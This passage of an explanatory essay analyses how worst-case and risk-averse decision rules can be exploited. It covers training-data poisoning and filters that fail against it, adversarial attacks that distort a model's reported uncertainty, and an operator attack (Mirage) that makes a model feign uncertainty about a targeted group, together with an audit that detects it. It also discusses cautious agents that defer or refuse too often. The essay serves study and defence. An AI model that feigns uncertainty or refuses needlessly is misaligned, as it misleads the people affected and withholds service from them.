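Mulumudi and colleagues also showed that a single observation can reverse the learner's choice, even when one option is actually much better. The probability of this falls as the sample grows, but only as a power of the sample size, and it never reaches zero. An adversary who can insert an observation doesn't have to rely on chance to cause the reversal.

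### Discarding the hardest examples

Machine-learning researchers ran into this problem while trying to make models fairer. A model with good average accuracy can do badly on a small group of people, and the developer may not know who belongs to which group. If every group makes up at least a share α of the population, no group's average loss can exceed the CVaR of the losses at level α (here a higher loss is worse). Training the model to lower the CVaR therefore protects every group without anyone having to identify them.

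The method worked poorly in practice, and Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) traced much of the trouble to bad data in *DORO*. They trained a small neural network on 5,049 examples from COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will commit another crime. The CVaR version was less accurate than an ordinary model, and its accuracy jumped up and down during training. When they removed the 1,000 examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, the CVaR version became accurate and stable. They then flipped 20% of the labels in the cleaned data, and the CVaR version became inaccurate and unstable again, while the ordinary model got only slightly worse. This second result is stronger evidence, because removing hard examples would make almost any task easier.

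Their remedy assumes that each training example comes from the true distribution with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution otherwise, a standard contamination model from the statistician Peter Huber. At each training step, the algorithm sorts a batch of examples by loss, discards the fraction ε with the highest losses, and computes the CVaR of the rest. In a batch of 10,000 with ε = 1% and α = 5%, it drops the 100 examples with the highest losses and trains on the next 495.

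Zhai and colleagues tested this on COMPAS and two larger datasets. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of faces, and the task was to recognise blond hair. CivilComments has 269,038 online comments, and the task was to spot toxic ones. The table gives each model's accuracy on the group where it was least accurate.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CVaR | CVaR with the hardest examples discarded |
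|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The improvement over plain CVaR is consistent, though on COMPAS it is under one percentage point. Training also remained unsteady. On CelebA, the worst group's accuracy varied between passes through the data, with a standard deviation of 21.5 points for CVaR and 16.8 with discarding, compared with 8.6 for ordinary training. The researchers also used group labels in the validation data to pick the best version of each model. Developers in this situation usually lack such labels, and the researchers found the choice very hard to make without them.

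The CelebA results also fit the ε/α effect well. The smallest group makes up about 0.8% of the data, so in theory α should be 0.8%, but the best results came from much larger values, around 25% for the discarding method. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. That noise could fill more than 60% of the tail at α = 0.8%, but only 2% at α = 25%. A developer who fears bad data may therefore have to use a larger tail that includes less extreme losses, and give up some of the protection for small groups that was the reason for using CVaR.

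The theoretical guarantee has the same weakness. It bounds the worst group's loss by the larger of three times the trimmed CVaR and (3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)), where σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss. With ε = 1% and α = 5%, the second quantity is about 6σ. But a group that makes up 5% of the data can't have an average loss above σ/√α, or about 4.5σ, however the developer trains the model. The theorem improves on this trivial limit only if ε is below roughly α/9, so the bad data could fill at most about a ninth of the tail.

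Discarding the worst records can remove evidence of real dangers as well as false ones. The original gamble loses $1,000 with 1% probability, so discarding the worst 1% of the records deletes every instance of the loss. The CVaR at 5% then rises from −200 to 0, and the agent no longer has any reason to refuse the gamble, which is what an adversary hiding the danger would want.

### An adversary who knows about the filter

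In Huber's model, the bad data can be arbitrary but don't depend on which honest examples the learner collected. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, assume a stronger adversary, who inspects the whole sample and then replaces a share ε of it with arbitrary data. They describe a case in which discarding the hardest examples fails.

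Suppose a learner wants to find the centre of a set of data points, each consisting of 10,000 measurements. The true centre is zero, and each measurement varies around it independently with a standard deviation of 1. Almost every uncorrupted point lies about 100 units from the centre, because the squared deviations add up to about 10,000. The adversary puts 1% of the points in one spot, also 100 units away, so their distance from the centre looks normal.

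The learner starts from the average of all the points, which the false ones have pulled 1 unit towards themselves. It then measures each point's squared distance from this estimate. For the false points it is 99² = 9,801, and for a typical honest point it is about 10,000. The false points look slightly easier than the honest ones, so the filter keeps them and throws away honest points, especially those on the far side. Li and colleagues argue that repeating the process may move the estimate closer and closer to the false points. The error is at least ε√d, where d is the number of measurements, so it grows as the data become richer. (Their example uses α = 100%, where CVaR is the plain average, so the fault lies in the filter and not in CVaR.)

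A better filter looks for the direction in which the data are most spread out. The variance in the direction of the false points is about 100, compared with 1 in any other direction. The filter reduces the weight of points that lie far out along that line and repeats until little unusual spread remains. This works because the false points all lie on the same side, a pattern that a filter based on distance alone can't detect.

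Li and colleagues use this kind of filter in a method that treats bad training data and later changes in the world as separate problems. To handle later changes, they use a worst-case rule based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The learner minimises its loss under the worst distribution within a distance ρ of the true one. For the models they study, this worst-case loss equals the average loss plus a penalty, ρζ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the size of the model's weights and ζ is how steeply the loss can rise. Because the penalty doesn't depend on the data, an adversary can't make the learner more cautious by planting extreme examples in the data, and can attack only the averages, which the filter protects.

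With enough data, the method's error is at most a constant times ‖w*‖σζ√ε, where w* is the best set of weights and σ now measures the spread of the honest data. The bound doesn't grow with the number of measurements, but reducing contamination from 1% to 0.01% makes it only ten times smaller. It also covers only linear models with convex losses, such as logistic regression, so it offers little guidance for a neural network or a general agent. Li and colleagues chose this setting partly because they consider CVaR a poor match for contaminated data. CVaR learns only from the most extreme points, which robust statistical methods ignore.

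Mulumudi and colleagues show that CVaR can still be estimated with a guarantee when some of the data is corrupted. Their estimator caps very large losses, splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. An adversary has to corrupt many blocks to move the median far. The error has the best possible rate, though it includes a contamination term that no estimator can avoid. The proof assumes that the adversary chooses the bad data without looking at the honest data, which is a serious limitation if the adversary has access to the log.

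### Making a model look unsure

An adversary can also attack the agent's estimate of its own uncertainty without changing the data. If the agent uses maxmin expected utility, a wider margin of error raises the highest level of danger in its range, just as the rival's alarming study did in the earlier example. The agent may then stop even though its best estimate of the danger hasn't changed. Simpler systems have the same weakness if they refuse to act, or call a human, whenever their confidence is low.

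*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a threat model in which an adversary makes small changes to an input, such as the pixels of an image, to alter the model's reported uncertainty, whether or not its answer is right. An overconfidence attack lowers the reported uncertainty, so that people trust answers they should check. An underconfidence attack raises it, so that they disregard good answers or waste time checking them. For instance, if a hospital has doctors review uncertain scans, an underconfidence attack could send them many scans that need no second look.

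The experiments tested only overconfidence attacks, which hide danger. They used image classifiers that estimate uncertainty in several ways, such as measuring how much five separately trained networks disagree. Changing each pixel by at most about 3% of its range cut the measured disagreement to almost nothing. Another test mixed 600 images of familiar kinds with 900 unfamiliar ones and altered the unfamiliar ones. Under the strongest attacks, the classifiers began to reject familiar images before unfamiliar ones. These results show that uncertainty estimates are easy to manipulate, but they aren't direct evidence that an adversary can create false alarms.

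An attack by Galil and El-Yaniv lowers a model's confidence in its correct answers and raises its confidence in its mistakes. The answers stay the same, so a user who checks only accuracy won't notice anything wrong.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) then asked whether an existing defence would help, in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs altered to cause mistakes, so that small changes no longer flip its answers. With two classes, a model is most uncertain at the boundary where its answer flips. An adversary who can't push an image to that boundary therefore can't make the model maximally uncertain.

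They tested 23 image classifiers that had already gone through adversarial training, using 8,000 images from each of two standard datasets. For each image, they estimated the highest and lowest uncertainty an adversary could produce. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when the model is certain and highest when it considers every class equally likely. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes and a maximum entropy of about 2.3, the average gap between the two estimates ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, except for one model at 0.15, where the researchers suspect their attack failed to find the model's weaknesses. On ImageNet, where the maximum is about 6.9, the gap ranged from 1.35 to 2.27. So even against defended models, an adversary could move the reported uncertainty across roughly 15% to 40% of the scale. All 23 models were defended, so we can't judge from these figures how much the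 defence improved on ordinary training.

Defending a model with adversarial training can also make a cautious agent defer too often. Ledda and colleagues proved, for an idealised two-class problem, that this training makes a model less confident than it should be. In the experiments, 21 of the 23 models were underconfident before any attack. One was right 39 percentage points more often than its confidence implied, and an underconfidence attack raised this gap only to 44 points because the model's confidence was already so low. A system that defers to a human when it is unsure would defer constantly with such a model, even without an attack.

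Obadinma and colleagues have proposed defences specifically against attacks on a model's uncertainty estimates. One trains the model on inputs altered to distort its confidence, and another adjusts its confidence scores after training.

### When the owner creates the uncertainty

Sometimes the operator of a system creates false uncertainty for its own benefit. A bank that openly rejected a certain group of applicants could get into trouble with regulators. It could instead make its model report low confidence for those applicants, then send them through a long manual review until many give up. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of attack is possible by building one, called Mirage. The operator exploits the trust that applicants and regulators place in a cautious rule.

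Mirage retrains a model so that it becomes unsure about a chosen group but still slightly favours the right answer. In the loan experiment, the group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan, about 2% of the data. The researchers aimed for about 60% confidence in the right answer, where 50% would be a coin toss. The model's accuracy on this group was 93.6% before the attack and 93.7% after it, so the bank would still be able to predict who was likely to repay while claiming to be unsure.

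Accuracy barely changed in the other experiments either. One model estimated people's ages from photographs. Its confidence fell for white men, who made up 23% of the images, but its overall accuracy went from 56.9% to 57.0%. An auditor who checked only whether the model was equally accurate for every group would find nothing wrong.

An auditor can detect the attack by checking the model's calibration. A well-calibrated model is right 60% of the time when it reports 60% confidence. After Mirage, the model reports 60% confidence for some people even though its answers about them are nearly always right. Confidential Guardian, the proposed defence, runs the model on a reference dataset, sorts the answers by reported confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each range. It flags the model if any gap exceeds a limit the auditor has set.

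Checking each range matters because the average can hide the problem. In the loan experiment, the average gap rose only from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points, but the gap in the range Mirage targeted was 11 points. That is still much less than the difference between 60% and 94%, probably because the range also contains applicants about whom the model is genuinely unsure. In an experiment where Mirage targeted pictures of willow trees, the gap in the targeted range was 58 points.

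A dishonest bank could show the auditor a different model, and an honest one might not want to reveal its model at all. Confidential Guardian addresses both problems with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement about secret information without revealing it. The bank commits to a model and proves that this model produced the answers in the audit. For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 megabytes of communication per reference case. For the age model, the researchers estimate 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per photograph, so an audit with 1,000 photographs would take nearly four days.

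The audit can only find false uncertainty about people who appear in the reference data. Rabanser and colleagues showed that detection became less reliable as they removed members of the targeted group from the dataset, so an auditor who doesn't suspect a particular group needs a broad sample. A bad result doesn't prove dishonesty, because models also become miscalibrated for innocent reasons, including the adversarial training described above. A bank can make the attack harder to detect by lowering the model's confidence by a smaller amount, but this also makes it harder to separate the targeted people from everyone else.

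Outsiders can abuse the same kind of fallback. Rabanser and colleagues describe work by Lorenz and colleagues (2023) in which an adversary poisons the training data so that the model hands many inputs over to a human. This costs the operator money and may make the system useless. Because the operator is the victim here, this attack needs a different defence from one in which the operator abuses the fallback.

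### Phantom obstacles and false alerts

A robot, car or aircraft may also react to a danger that exists only in its sensor readings. Most evidence for deliberate attacks of this kind comes from demonstrations. In 2019, Yulong Cao and colleagues showed that false laser signals could make self-driving software detect an obstacle on an empty road. In simulation, the car braked hard or stayed stopped. In 2020, Ben Nassi and colleagues showed that a Tesla's driver-assistance system could mistake a projected image of a person for a real person.

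Most false alarms outside the laboratory have involved no adversary. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received collision alerts although no other aircraft were nearby, and some broke off their landings. Senator Ted Cruz later said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by testing counter-drone equipment. The alerts seem to have been unintentional, so this isn't a case of exploitation, but it shows that false signals can set off protective manoeuvres in real traffic.

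Risk aversion isn't to blame for such cases, because almost any sensible decision rule makes an agent easy to steer when a precaution is very cheap compared with the disaster. Suppose that breaking off a landing costs $5,000 and a collision costs $500 million. A risk-neutral crew should obey an alert unless fewer than about one in 100,000 alerts is real. An adversary could send thousands of false alerts for every real one, and the crew would still be right to obey each of them unless it had some other way to check.

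Risk aversion makes more difference when the precaution is expensive or the supposed disaster is moderate. Suppose a delivery robot gains $10 for finishing a trip and loses $1,000 in a crash, as in the stop-or-continue example. If an adversary sends so many false signals that only one alarm in 500 is genuine, a risk-neutral robot finishes the trip despite an alarm, while one using CVaR at 5% or CARA with a = 0.01 abandons the trip at every alarm.

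The precaution may itself be dangerous, as when a car brakes suddenly with another close behind it. An adversary can then cause an accident by faking an obstacle. A robot that weighs both risks may sometimes do better to slow down gently. But a maximin robot brakes as hard as it can whenever hitting the obstacle would be worse than being hit from behind, however unlikely the obstacle is to exist.

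## Can someone profit by keeping a worst-case agent uncertain?

The attacks in the last two sections needed a false warning, a forged record or a phantom obstacle. But an agent that assumes the worst about anything it doesn't know can also lose to someone who leaves out a detail without saying anything false. Economists have studied this in contracts, auctions and public messages, mostly with agents that use maxmin expected utility, which means they rank each action by its expected utility under the least favourable forecast they consider.

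### A contract that doesn't say which result pays

*Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2024) studies a client who can see the result of an agent's work but not the effort behind it. In one example, the job either fails or succeeds in one of two ways, which I'll call red and blue. Either success is worth $200 to the client (all amounts are the paper's multiplied by 100).

| Agent's choice | Cost to the agent | Failure | Red | Blue |
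|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Red work only | $25 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Blue work only | $25 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Full effort | $75 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose first that the client writes a clear contract. Moving from red work to full effort costs the agent another $50 and gives it a 50% chance of the blue payment, so the blue payment must be at least $100. By the same reasoning, the red payment must be at least $100. The client therefore pays $100 for full effort and keeps $100, and the agent makes a profit of $25.

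Now suppose the client promises $150 for one colour and nothing for the other, without saying which. Full effort earns the agent $75 on average under either scheme, which just covers its cost. A maxmin agent values red work at −$25, because it earns nothing if only blue pays, and values blue work at −$25 for the same reason. The agent is therefore indifferent between full effort and doing nothing. Economists usually assume that an indifferent agent does what the client asks, and a slightly higher payment would make the agent prefer full effort. The client now keeps $125, which is $25 more than before, and the agent's profit falls by the same amount.

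This contract would backfire on a risk-neutral agent that gave each scheme a 50% chance. It would expect red work to earn $37.50, for a profit of $12.50, and would prefer it to full effort. The client would keep only $62.50. A CARA or CVaR agent with the same beliefs would see full effort as a gamble with an average profit of zero and turn it down. The client's strategy depends on the agent assigning no probabilities to the two schemes.

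It also works only if the agent believes the client might use either scheme. If red paid $150 under one scheme and blue paid $200 under the other, full effort would cost the client $75 or $100 on average. The agent could guess that the client would pick the cheaper scheme, and would do only red work. Dütting and colleagues therefore require every scheme to cost the client the same amount when the agent does what the client wants. They prove that this condition costs the client nothing, because the client can always scale down a scheme that is too generous. In their model, the client also has to choose the scheme before the result is known. A client who could choose afterward would declare after every red success that only blue paid, and an agent that expected this wouldn't work at all.

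If no result can cost the client money, vagueness can multiply the client's profit by at most the number of actions minus one, which is three in this example. The client therefore gains nothing from vagueness when there are only two actions. If some results can cost the client money, there is no upper limit. The agent sometimes gains too. In another of the paper's examples, both sides end up better off because the vague contract makes a more ambitious action worthwhile.

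An agent can protect itself by accepting only contracts that pay a single percentage of the value it creates. If the client is vague about the percentage, the lowest possible percentage is the worst case for every action, so the agent behaves as it would under a clear contract at that rate. A base fee plus a commission doesn't give the same protection if the client is vague about both, because one possible contract might have the lower fee and another the lower commission.

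The agent can also protect itself by tossing a coin, doing red work on heads and blue work on tails. It then has a 25% chance of each colour and earns $37.50 on average under either scheme. Its profit is $12.50, more than it would make from full effort, so the client has to go back to paying $100 to get full effort. Dütting and colleagues prove that the client's advantage from vagueness always disappears if the agent can randomise in this way.

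However, once the coin lands on heads, the agent faces red work again, and its worst case is again −$25. If it recalculates then, it will abandon the plan. This is partly why economists disagree about whether a private coin toss removes ambiguity.

An operator could try the same thing on an AI by telling it that one of two scoring rules will determine its reward. The AI would be vulnerable if it used maxmin across the rules, had at least three actions available, and either couldn't randomise or recalculated its worst case after randomising. Software can easily draw a random number, so the hard part for a designer is making the AI carry out the plan that the number selects.

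### An auction that exploits the fear of losing

An agent loses even more by recalculating when someone makes it a series of offers. *A Dynamic Mechanism and Surplus Extraction Under Ambiguity* (Bose and Daripa, 2009) describes a seller with one item and two potential buyers. Each buyer knows its own value for the item but not the other's. The buyer puts a weight of 1 − ε on an ordinary forecast of its rival's value, and the remaining ε on whatever distribution would be worst for itself. This has the same form as Huber's model of contaminated data, except that ε now measures the buyer's doubt.

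The seller publishes a list of falling prices and promises to stick to it. At each price she approaches the buyers one at a time, in random order and in secret. A buyer can buy the item for certain at the current price or wait for the next price and risk losing it.

Suppose ε is 20%, a buyer values the item at $900, and the price has fallen to $880 and will next fall to $875. Buying now gives a certain profit of $20. Waiting gives a profit of $25 if the item is still there, but under the worst forecast there is at least a 20% chance that the rival will take it first. Waiting is therefore worth at most 0.8 × $25 = $20, so the buyer accepts $880.

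In general, if each price cut is Δ, the buyer accepts once its profit reaches Δ(1 − ε)/ε, if not before. It may have just missed this level at the previous price, so its profit can be almost Δ/ε, or $25 in the example. Cuts of $1 lower this limit to $5, and cuts of 10 cents lower it to 50 cents. By making the cuts small enough, the seller can therefore leave buyers with as little profit as she likes. If she starts close to the highest possible value and continues almost to zero, she also sells to nearly everyone.

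This doesn't work on a buyer with a single smooth forecast. When the price cuts get smaller, its estimate of the chance that the rival will buy during the next step shrinks too, so the risk of waiting stays in proportion to the reward. For the maxmin buyer, that risk never falls below ε, so the seller can exploit even a 1% doubt by making the steps small enough.

Most of the buyers' loss comes from the repeated offers. Bose, Ozdenoren and Pape (2006), in *Optimal auctions with ambiguity*, worked out the best auction for a seller who asks for bids only once. Such a seller can do well by insuring the buyers, so that each one gets the same payoff whatever its rival bids. Her revenue rises with the buyers' doubt, but if values are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000 and ε is 20%, a buyer with the highest value still keeps about $320, compared with $375 if it had no doubt. In Bose and Daripa's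 numerical version of the falling-price auction, which starts at $950 and drops by about $5 at a time, the same buyer keeps $50. Those who buy at later prices keep at most about $24.

The buyer would have done better to make a plan before the auction and follow it. Bose and Daripa illustrate the problem with a buyer who may get a chance to make $10 now and, if it refuses, a chance to make $15 later. It considers two forecasts:

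| | No offer | First offer only | Both offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 1 | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| Forecast 2 | 80% | 10% | 10% |

Before any offer arrives, the plan to accept the first one is worth 11% × $10 = $1.10 in the worst case, and the plan to hold out for the second is worth 10% × $15 = $1.50, so the buyer plans to hold out. Once the first offer arrives, accepting it is worth a certain $10. Holding out is worth only $7.50 in the worst case, because the second forecast puts the chance of a further offer at 10/20, so the buyer accepts.

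The buyer's worst case has changed, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Before the first offer came, accepting it looked worst under the forecast in which it rarely comes. Now that it has come, the buyer worries more about the forecast in which the second offer often fails to follow. This buyer is not dynamically consistent, meaning that its later choices don't always match the plan it would have chosen in advance. According to Bose and Daripa, a buyer who could commit to a plan would keep at least as much in the falling-price auction as in the best one-shot auction. Tossing a coin doesn't help here, because accepting has a certain payoff, which can't offset the uncertainty about waiting.

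An AI that bids for its owner would be vulnerable to this if it recalculated its worst case at every offer and couldn't commit to a plan. Its forecasts would also have to include, at every price, one in which the rival is about to buy. If it used only a short list of smooth forecasts, it would keep some of its profit. The seller has to stick to the price list and approach buyers one at a time. If she offered the item to both at once and drew lots when both accepted, accepting would be uncertain too, and she could no longer extract nearly everything. She doesn't need to know ε exactly, only that it is above some minimum.

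### Messages with two possible meanings

A person who controls what an agent learns can also be vague about what the information means. In the standard model of persuasion, a sender designs a test, commits to it, and lets a receiver see the result. The sender can't lie about the result but can choose how much the test reveals.

*Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng, 2021) gives the example of a politician who wants a voter to keep the status quo. A new policy is equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose it gains the voter $200 if good and costs $100 if bad (amounts that fit Cheng's example). Without further information, the voter chooses the new policy, which is worth $50 on average. The politician's best unambiguous test reports "keep the status quo" whenever the policy is bad and half the time when it is good. After that report, the policy has a one-in-three chance of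 being good, so the voter is indifferent and keeps the status quo. This happens 75% of the time.

A vague test can do better for the politician. Suppose a light turns red or blue depending on whether the policy is good or bad, but nobody knows which colour means "good". A maxmin voter who sees red considers the possibility that red means "bad", in which case the new policy would lose $100, and so keeps the status quo. The voter does the same after seeing blue. The politician now gets the status quo every time, and the voter loses a choice worth $50 by looking at the light, even though it gained no information from doing so. Beauchêne, Li and Li described gains of this kind in 2019.

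Cheng traces these gains to the voter's change of mind. Before the light comes on, the plan "choose the new policy whatever the colour" is worth $50 under either meaning, while "always keep the status quo" is worth nothing. A voter who committed to a plan at this stage would ignore the light.

Cheng's theorem generalises the point. If both sides use maxmin expected utility and the receiver follows its best advance plan, the sender gains nothing by being vague. The proof has three steps:

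1. The receiver picks the plan with the best worst case over all the tests that might be in use. By the minimax theorem, this plan is also the best response to one particular clear test among them (or to a mixture of them, which is itself a clear test).
2. The sender also judges the vague test by its worst case, which can't be better for her than that clear test when the receiver follows the same plan.
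3. The sender could therefore have announced the clear test openly and done at least as well.

The theorem assumes that both sides consider the same set of tests and that the sender doesn't control which one is used. In the voter's case, it implies that the politician, by her own worst-case reckoning, can't get the status quo more than 75% of the time.

### A sender who doesn't fear the worst

The second step is the weak point against adversaries, because someone trying to exploit a cautious AI has no reason to be equally cautious. Cheng shows that a less cautious sender can sometimes gain even if the receiver sticks to its plan, although not in the voter example.

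Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, give an example in which vagueness does help. A regulator designs a stress test for banks, which are equally likely to be weak or healthy, and an investor sees the result. In each cell below, the first number is the regulator's payoff and the second is the investor's. (The names of the investments are mine.)

| | Cautious investment | Expansion | Speculation |
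|---|---|---|---|
| Banks are weak | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −4, 2 |
| Banks are healthy | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | −4, −4 |

The regulator would like the investor to be cautious when the banks are weak and expand when they are healthy. But if the investor knew the test was accurate, it would speculate whenever the test reported weakness. The best clear test therefore reports "weak" for all weak banks and a quarter of healthy ones. After a "weak" report, there is still a 20% chance that the banks are healthy, which is just enough to deter speculation. Both sides get an average payoff of 1.25.

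Suppose a third party runs either a fully accurate test or a dummy that always reports "weak". If a maxmin investor speculates after "weak", it averages 2 with the accurate test but −1 with the dummy. If it invests cautiously after "weak" and expands after "healthy", it averages 1.5 with the accurate test and 0.5 with the dummy. It prefers the second plan because the worst case is better, however unlikely the dummy is. A risk-neutral regulator who thinks the accurate test is 99% likely therefore expects 1.49, close to the 1.5 she would get if she chose the investments herself. A maxmin regulator would value the arrangement at only 0.5 and prefer the clear test, as Cheng's theorem implies.

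Cheng and colleagues find that a risk-neutral sender facing a maxmin receiver never needs more than two tests to get close to her best result. She can do this while leaving the receiver, by its own measure, no better off than it would be without the information. Here the investor values the arrangement at 0.5, the same as having no test.

It's debatable whether this is exploitation. If the regulator's odds are right, the investor also averages 1.49, which is more than it would get from the best clear test. Speculating would have earned it almost 2, but the regulator would never have offered an accurate test if she had expected it to speculate.

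The sender gains much less from a moderately cautious receiver. In one version of the example, the investor gives extra weight to the worse test but still considers the other. The regulator then does best by making the accurate test 78% likely, which gives her about 1.28 instead of 1.25. Cheng and colleagues prove that vagueness never helps the sender if such a receiver has only two actions. The gain also disappears if both sides know that the sender has found out in advance which test will run, so she needs a third party or a random device that keeps her from finding out.

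### What sticking to a plan protects

A receiver that sticks to its best advance plan never ends up worse off, by its own valuation, than it would with no message. A receiver that recalculates can end up worse off, and may be willing to pay to avoid hearing the message. The voter in the earlier example would pay up to $50 not to see the light.

Vague messages can still help the sender when the receiver is consistent. Cheng and colleagues consider a seller who recommends products to a buyer who would otherwise walk away. If walking away has a guaranteed payoff, vague recommendations never help the seller against a buyer who recalculates after each message. With two or more products, they almost always help a risk-neutral seller against a buyer who sticks to a plan, though the buyer can gain as well. If there is only one product and buying it has a guaranteed payoff, the results are reversed,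 provided that the buyer who recalculates is cautious enough. A tester checking whether vague messages can steer an AI would therefore first have to find out whether it recalculates or sticks to a plan.

An AI could be dynamically consistent either by committing to its plan or by working out which single probability distribution would justify the plan and updating it by Bayes' rule as messages arrive. Either way, it has to know in advance what messages it might receive and what they could mean. That is a reasonable assumption for an auction with published rules, but less so for an agent that reads whatever strangers send it.

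The no-gain theorem also assumes that the receiver knows how likely each state of the world is. The voter knows that the policy has a 50% chance of being good and is unsure only about what the light means. Designers usually give an AI a worst-case rule because they don't trust the probabilities it assigns to states of the world, so this assumption is unlikely to hold where the theorem would be most useful.

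*Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity* (Cheng, 2025) studies the case where both sides also consider a range of probabilities for the state of the world. The original proof fails here because the worst case that justifies the receiver's plan may combine one test with a pessimistic prior and another with an optimistic one, and the plan may not be the best response to any single clear test. Cheng proves that the sender still gains nothing if there are two possible states and two actions, which includes the voter's case. The general case remains open, so we don't know whether a plan-following maxmin agent with three or more options is safe even from a maxmin sender. Cheng and colleagues also show that if a risk-neutral sender can gain from vagueness when the odds are known, she can still gain when the odds are slightly ambiguous.

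## When does a risk-averse rule choose the riskier action?

In most of the cases so far, an adversary gained because a cautious agent gave something up. But an agent can also follow a risk-averse rule correctly and still choose the more dangerous option. This can happen if the agent has seen too few outcomes, if its records understate the worst of them, or if its rule guards only against unknown odds and is risk-neutral about gambles with known odds. People who work under a risk limit can also learn to meet it while still taking the risk, as has happened at banks.

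### An asset that happened to win every time

An agent has $100 to invest and two months of records for two assets.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset A | +1% | −1% |
| Asset B | −1% | −2% |

The agent tries to make its return in the worst month as high as possible. It puts a share w of its money in A and the remaining 1 − w in B. w can exceed 1 because the agent can sell B short, which means borrowing B, selling it and using the proceeds to buy more A. On these records, the portfolio returns 2w − 1 percent in month 1 and w − 2 percent in month 2, so month 2 is the worse month for any positive w.

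If the agent buys $100 of A, its worst month is a loss of 1%. If it buys $1,000 of A by selling $900 of B short, its worst month is a gain of 8%. A larger bet always looks safer, so there is no best portfolio. The larger bet is dangerous in a month when B does better. If A falls 1% and B rises 2%, the agent with the large bet loses $28, while an agent holding only A loses $1.

Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008), in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, explain the problem with two assets, A and B, over two months. If A returns more in one month and B in the other, a large bet on either makes one of the months very bad, so the agent chooses a mixture. If the two assets' returns are independent and have the same distribution, the same asset returns more in both months half the time, so the probability that a best portfolio exists is 1/2.

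The same thing can happen with any coherent risk measure. Write ρ(w) for the risk of portfolio w as measured on the sample, with lower numbers better. The measure is coherent if it meets four conditions:

- **Monotonicity:** a portfolio that never loses has a risk of zero or less.
- **Subadditivity:** the risk of two portfolios held together is at most the sum of their separate risks.
- **Positive homogeneity:** doubling a portfolio doubles its risk, and likewise for any other positive factor.
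- **Translation invariance:** adding a sure gain of c lowers the risk by c.

CVaR meets all four once losses count as positive numbers. So do the worst loss and maxmin expected utility with utility equal to money. VaR fails subadditivity. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits prove that if some portfolio u beats another portfolio v throughout the sample, no portfolio minimises ρ. The proof is short:

1. Let d be the combination of buying u and selling the same amount of v short. It costs nothing, and it gains at least some amount c > 0 in every period. If someone took c away each time, d would still never lose, so monotonicity and translation invariance give ρ(d) ≤ −c.
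2. Suppose some portfolio w* had the lowest possible risk. Since d costs nothing, the agent could also afford w* + kd for any k > 0.
3. By subadditivity and positive homogeneity, ρ(w* + kd) ≤ ρ(w*) + kρ(d) ≤ ρ(w*) − kc. That is lower than ρ(w*), which contradicts the assumption, and it keeps falling as k grows.

(The published theorem also allows ties in some periods, but step 1 needs a win in every period. When returns vary continuously, exact ties have probability zero.)

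For an agent that minimises its worst loss, these are the only samples without a solution. Kondor, Pafka and Nagy (2005), in *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures*, worked out how often a solution exists with N assets and T periods:

p = (1/2^(T−1)) × Σ C(T−1, k), summed from k = N−1 to k = T−1,

where C(T−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from T−1. This is the same as the chance of getting at least N−1 heads in T−1 tosses of a fair coin. For two assets and two periods it gives 1/2. For five assets and ten periods it gives 382/512, or about 75%, and for five assets and 20 periods about 99.8%. The formula holds for normally distributed returns, whether or not they are correlated, and for the wider family of elliptical distributions. With CVaR or any other coherent measure, a solution is at most this likely.

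Other rules don't necessarily do better. A CARA agent that treated the sample as the true distribution would fail whenever the worst-loss agent did, because each increase in the bet would bring its utility closer to 1 without ever reaching it. A risk-neutral agent that could sell short without limit would fail in almost every sample, since it would bet everything it could borrow on the asset with the higher average. Risk aversion thus makes the runaway bet rarer. Kondor and colleagues were surprised that a CVaR agent becomes less likely to find a solution as it averages over more of the data, but this happens because the extra averaging brings it closer to the risk-neutral rule.

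### How much data the agent needs

An agent that minimises variance avoids the runaway bet, because variance penalises an unusually large gain as much as an equally large loss. It can find a best portfolio whenever its sample has more periods (T) than assets (N). For large portfolios of assets with normally distributed returns, Kondor and colleagues find that the true risk of the portfolio chosen from the sample is 1/√(1 − N/T) times the lowest achievable risk.

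CVaR needs far more data. Ciliberti, Kondor and Mézard, in *On the Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, calculated that when α is 10% or less, a large portfolio needs about two periods per asset for a solution to exist. Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, calculated how many periods per asset it needs for a good solution. The table compares their figures with those from the variance formula.

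| What the agent minimises | Periods per asset for 10% excess risk | Periods per asset for 5% excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | about 6 | about 11 |
| CVaR at 5% | 24 | 47 |
| CVaR at 2.5% | 35 | 72 |

To limit excess risk to 5% when minimizing CVaR at 2.5% across 100 stocks, the agent needs 7,200 daily returns, or nearly 29 years of prices. If it minimized variance instead, it would need a little over four years. These figures assume normally distributed returns, and Caccioli and colleagues found larger errors in simulations with heavy tails.

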